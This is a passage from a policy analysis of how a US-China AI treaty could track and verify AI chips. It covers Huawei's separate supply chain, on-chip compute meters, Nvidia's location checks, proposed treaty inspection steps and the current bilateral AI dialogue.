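| Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult | Adds chips that foreign suppliers have no sales records for |
| Governments cannot track new production | Difficult | Adds factories that only Beijing can open to inspectors |
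| States refuse international verification | Reversible | Makes refusal cheaper, since foreign suppliers have less to withhold |
| Algorithms need less compute every year | Almost impossible | Probably small, though scarce compute rewards efficiency |
| A developer releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Lets more developers train one without foreign chips |

Barnett thinks losing track of new chip production could lead directly to a dangerous model and would make several other problems worse. Better algorithms, or methods of training one model across many small sites, would be more dangerous if there were more unmonitored chips to run them on. But he considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them.

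He advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated by allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries that are likely to accept inspections later. This seems to conflict with Sastry and colleagues' warning that cutting China off encourages a separate supply chain. The conflict is smaller if governments treat chips and equipment differently, since chip bans help Huawei and equipment bans hold it back. A government that cared only about oversight would therefore withhold the equipment and sell or rent out chips that it could track.

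Barnett also recommends that small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. Washington, however, is moving to restrict renting by Chinese customers. When ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the operator knows how many it uses and for how long, and American officials have some authority over the operator. If the November 2026 rule pushes that work onto Ascend chips in China, those officials lose this source of information.

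Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a similar argument about models whose weights anyone can download. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places with little oversight. One of his examples is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months before American prosecutors dismantled it in 2025. The example shows that buyers evade controls, but it is weaker evidence that they would have accepted supervision if Washington had offered it.

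### Finding the chips and checking their use

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch organisation Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing forbidden work at monitored sites, tracking every new chip to such a site, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because smaller hidden sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Known sites also become more expensive to monitor as they get smaller, but inspectors can still switch off their power.

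Public records already leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI identified the data centres that house 15% of these chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of small companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Most of the untraced chips are therefore outside China, and a treaty's inspectors would have many chips to look for even without a second supply chain. Intelligence agencies can find far more than an open-source project can, but Scher and colleagues still expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

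If inspectors can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because nearly all leading AI chips depend on the same few suppliers of packaging, high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines. An Ascend 950 with Chinese memory bypasses these suppliers, so inspectors would have to start tracking it inside Chinese factories. Six of the eight treaty proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting chip factories.

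Checking what monitored chips are doing is a separate technical problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can also tell AI training from other work by power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one test on ten types of model. That test didn't include attempts to deceive the software, and nobody has systematically tested how well it detects disguised training runs.

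The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least mature. One is a meter built into the chip. In one design, each chip has an allowance of computation and stops when the allowance is used up, unless it receives a new licence with a valid digital signature. The circuits would be small. Ten thousand security blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But nobody has shown a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, the meters would be in common use between late 2031 and 2034. By then Huawei could be making millions of chips a year, which meters in Nvidia's chips would not monitor.

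Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof as long as they reveal tampering, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors rely on. This is a more realistic standard for a deal between two governments, since each could open and modify the chips on its own territory. It works only if inspectors can regularly visit the chips to check the seals.

### Nvidia's location checks

Location checks are closer to practical use than meters. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly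 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in a machine closer to the server.

Such location checks could help catch smugglers, but they would miss much of the Chinese compute that matters for oversight. Huawei's chips don't run Nvidia's software, and no American law can make Huawei add a similar feature. Smugglers can also leave optional software uninstalled or keep chips off the internet. Barnett therefore wants governments to require tamper-resistant checks that are always on, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified. This requirement would cover only new generations of chips, not those already in China. Location checks also miss remote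 use, since a rented chip in Malaysia passes even when its user is in Shanghai.

The checks also make Chinese officials more suspicious of American chips. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. That July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off-switches. The proposal gave Beijing another reason to tell its companies to buy Huawei's chips, which no foreign government can track.

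Beijing is unlikely to allow American tracking features on chips in its own data centres, though it might accept inspection on equal terms. A treaty could also start without chip features, with inspectors measuring a site's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. These measurements work for both Ascend and Nvidia chips, but they reveal less about what the chips are doing than chip features would.

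### The case for mutual counting

A second supply chain could still be monitored, because China's AI chip production depends on very few factories. SMIC makes the processors, and HLMC may soon do so too. Epoch AI's estimate includes only two Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider it quite feasible to monitor production. Two governments could each count the chips made on their own territory and send inspectors to check the other's count.

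A complete split might make some of China's chips easier to trace. Smuggled Nvidia chips, which the Institute for Progress estimates at about 0.9 million H100e for 2026, are among the hardest to trace because smugglers falsify the records. If Chinese buyers switched to Huawei, the manufacturer would have a record of each chip, and Beijing could order it to hand over the list. Foreign inspectors would need a deal to see that list.

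#### What a deal would need

The MIRI treaty is one of the most detailed attempts to write such a deal. The United States and China would lead it through a council in which each has a veto. The main steps are:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of more than 16 H100e on its territory, moves the chips to declared sites and submits a register with serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
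2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory through memory production, testing, packaging and assembly to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
3. A developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who are both physically present.
4. Each country can demand inspections of sites that it suspects, and it continues its own intelligence gathering.

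Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections under past arms control treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile production sites, including checks on large vehicles leaving them. Under START I, the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But those inspectors counted thousands of warheads and large missiles, whereas Huawei alone makes more than a million accelerators a year, each small enough to carry by hand.

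The count would have to be extremely accurate, because about 1 in 2,300 of Huawei's 2026 chips would be enough to break the 10^24 ban. Even an estimate accurate to within 1% could miss a violation, and outside estimates are much less accurate than that. The Institute for Progress puts China's total compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6 million. The difference is enough for more than 3,000 forbidden runs at once.

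Low yields would make cheating easier. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 79 of the 177 Ascend 950 dies on a wafer work. Suppose SMIC reported 74 and secretly kept the other five. Over the 27,000 wafers needed for the 950s in Epoch AI's model, it would collect 135,000 dies, enough for 67,500 chips or about 34,000 H100e. Inspectors who knew only how many wafers went in could not rule this out, because yields vary. They would have to watch the testing and account for every die, including the bad ones. The MIRI treaty applies this principle to finished chips by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

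The 950PR would complicate the count further. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory. This rule works well for Nvidia's products but would need changing for Chinese ones if the 950PR uses slower memory, as Epoch AI believes. In that case, inspectors who relied on it would miss half of the Ascends made in 2026, with 43% of their combined computing power. They could still recognise the dies at SMIC, because an Ascend 950 die has almost three times the area of a Kirin phone processor's die.

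The same demands would apply to the United States and its allies, which have many more chips to declare. Chinese inspectors would need access to American data centres, where companies keep their most valuable hardware, and to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

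#### Depending on consent

The strongest objection to mutual counting is that it works only as long as both governments want it to. Today Washington learns a lot about Chinese compute without asking Beijing. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, Malaysian operators keep billing records, and toolmakers know which machines they delivered to Chinese factories. ASML also gets some idea of which machines are still running from its service visits. The servicing ban proposed in the MATCH Act would end those visits. If China bought nothing from these companies, foreign governments would have to rely on spies, satellites and whatever Beijing agreed to show them.

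A country with its own supply chain could also leave a treaty more easily. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry with foreign equipment and then withdraw. Their draft would therefore require council consensus for transfers of chipmaking equipment, but would normally let members sell each other chips. Access to foreign chips is one reward for joining, and it matters less to a country that makes enough of its own. By reducing this leverage, Chinese self-sufficiency would weaken the treaty as well as American trade policy.

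Governments may still reach a deal without such leverage if both fear the technology more than each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile factories even though the United States had no chokepoint over the Soviet ones. Barnett similarly argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be willing to enforce the rules on others. He rates a refusal to accept verification as reversible, unlike most of the technical problems on his list. Political will can return after a crisis, but governments will still be unable to account for chips that nobody recorded in the meantime.

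### China's own rules

China regulates AI more than talk of an AI race suggests, but its rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow national rules on content and training data. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules set no training-compute threshold and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public, so a developer can train a very large model and use it internally without meeting these requirements.

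China's national AI safety framework, which a technical committee updated in September 2025, covers the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems, but it is only guidance and no inspectors enforce it. Beijing could still impose a compute threshold quickly, since it already tells state-funded data centres which chips to buy and is planning a national network of these centres. It would find it harder to convince Washington that it was enforcing the threshold on its own laboratories.

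### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have so far made no public commitment to count chips. Their officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Neither defines an incident, and their wording is almost identical, except that Washington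 uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would hold the next meeting of their dialogue in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

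Washington published its rule on foreign data centres two days before the summit, and the rule took effect on the summit's second day. American officials were restricting the rented compute they can observe most easily even as they prepared to discuss shared risks with Beijing.

An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods need much less trust than chip inspections. If an AI system caused a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, a quick call might stop the other government from treating it as deliberate. Shared testing methods would help both countries recognise a dangerous model. But each government would have to take the other's word about which models it had tested, and neither step would reveal a secret training run.

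Scher and colleagues propose starting with such confidence-building steps and working up to inspections. Barnett suggests that the two governments also share the locations of their major AI data centres. A list of sites would be easier to agree on than a count of every chip, and each side could check the other's largest sites by satellite, whether those sites use Nvidia or Huawei chips.
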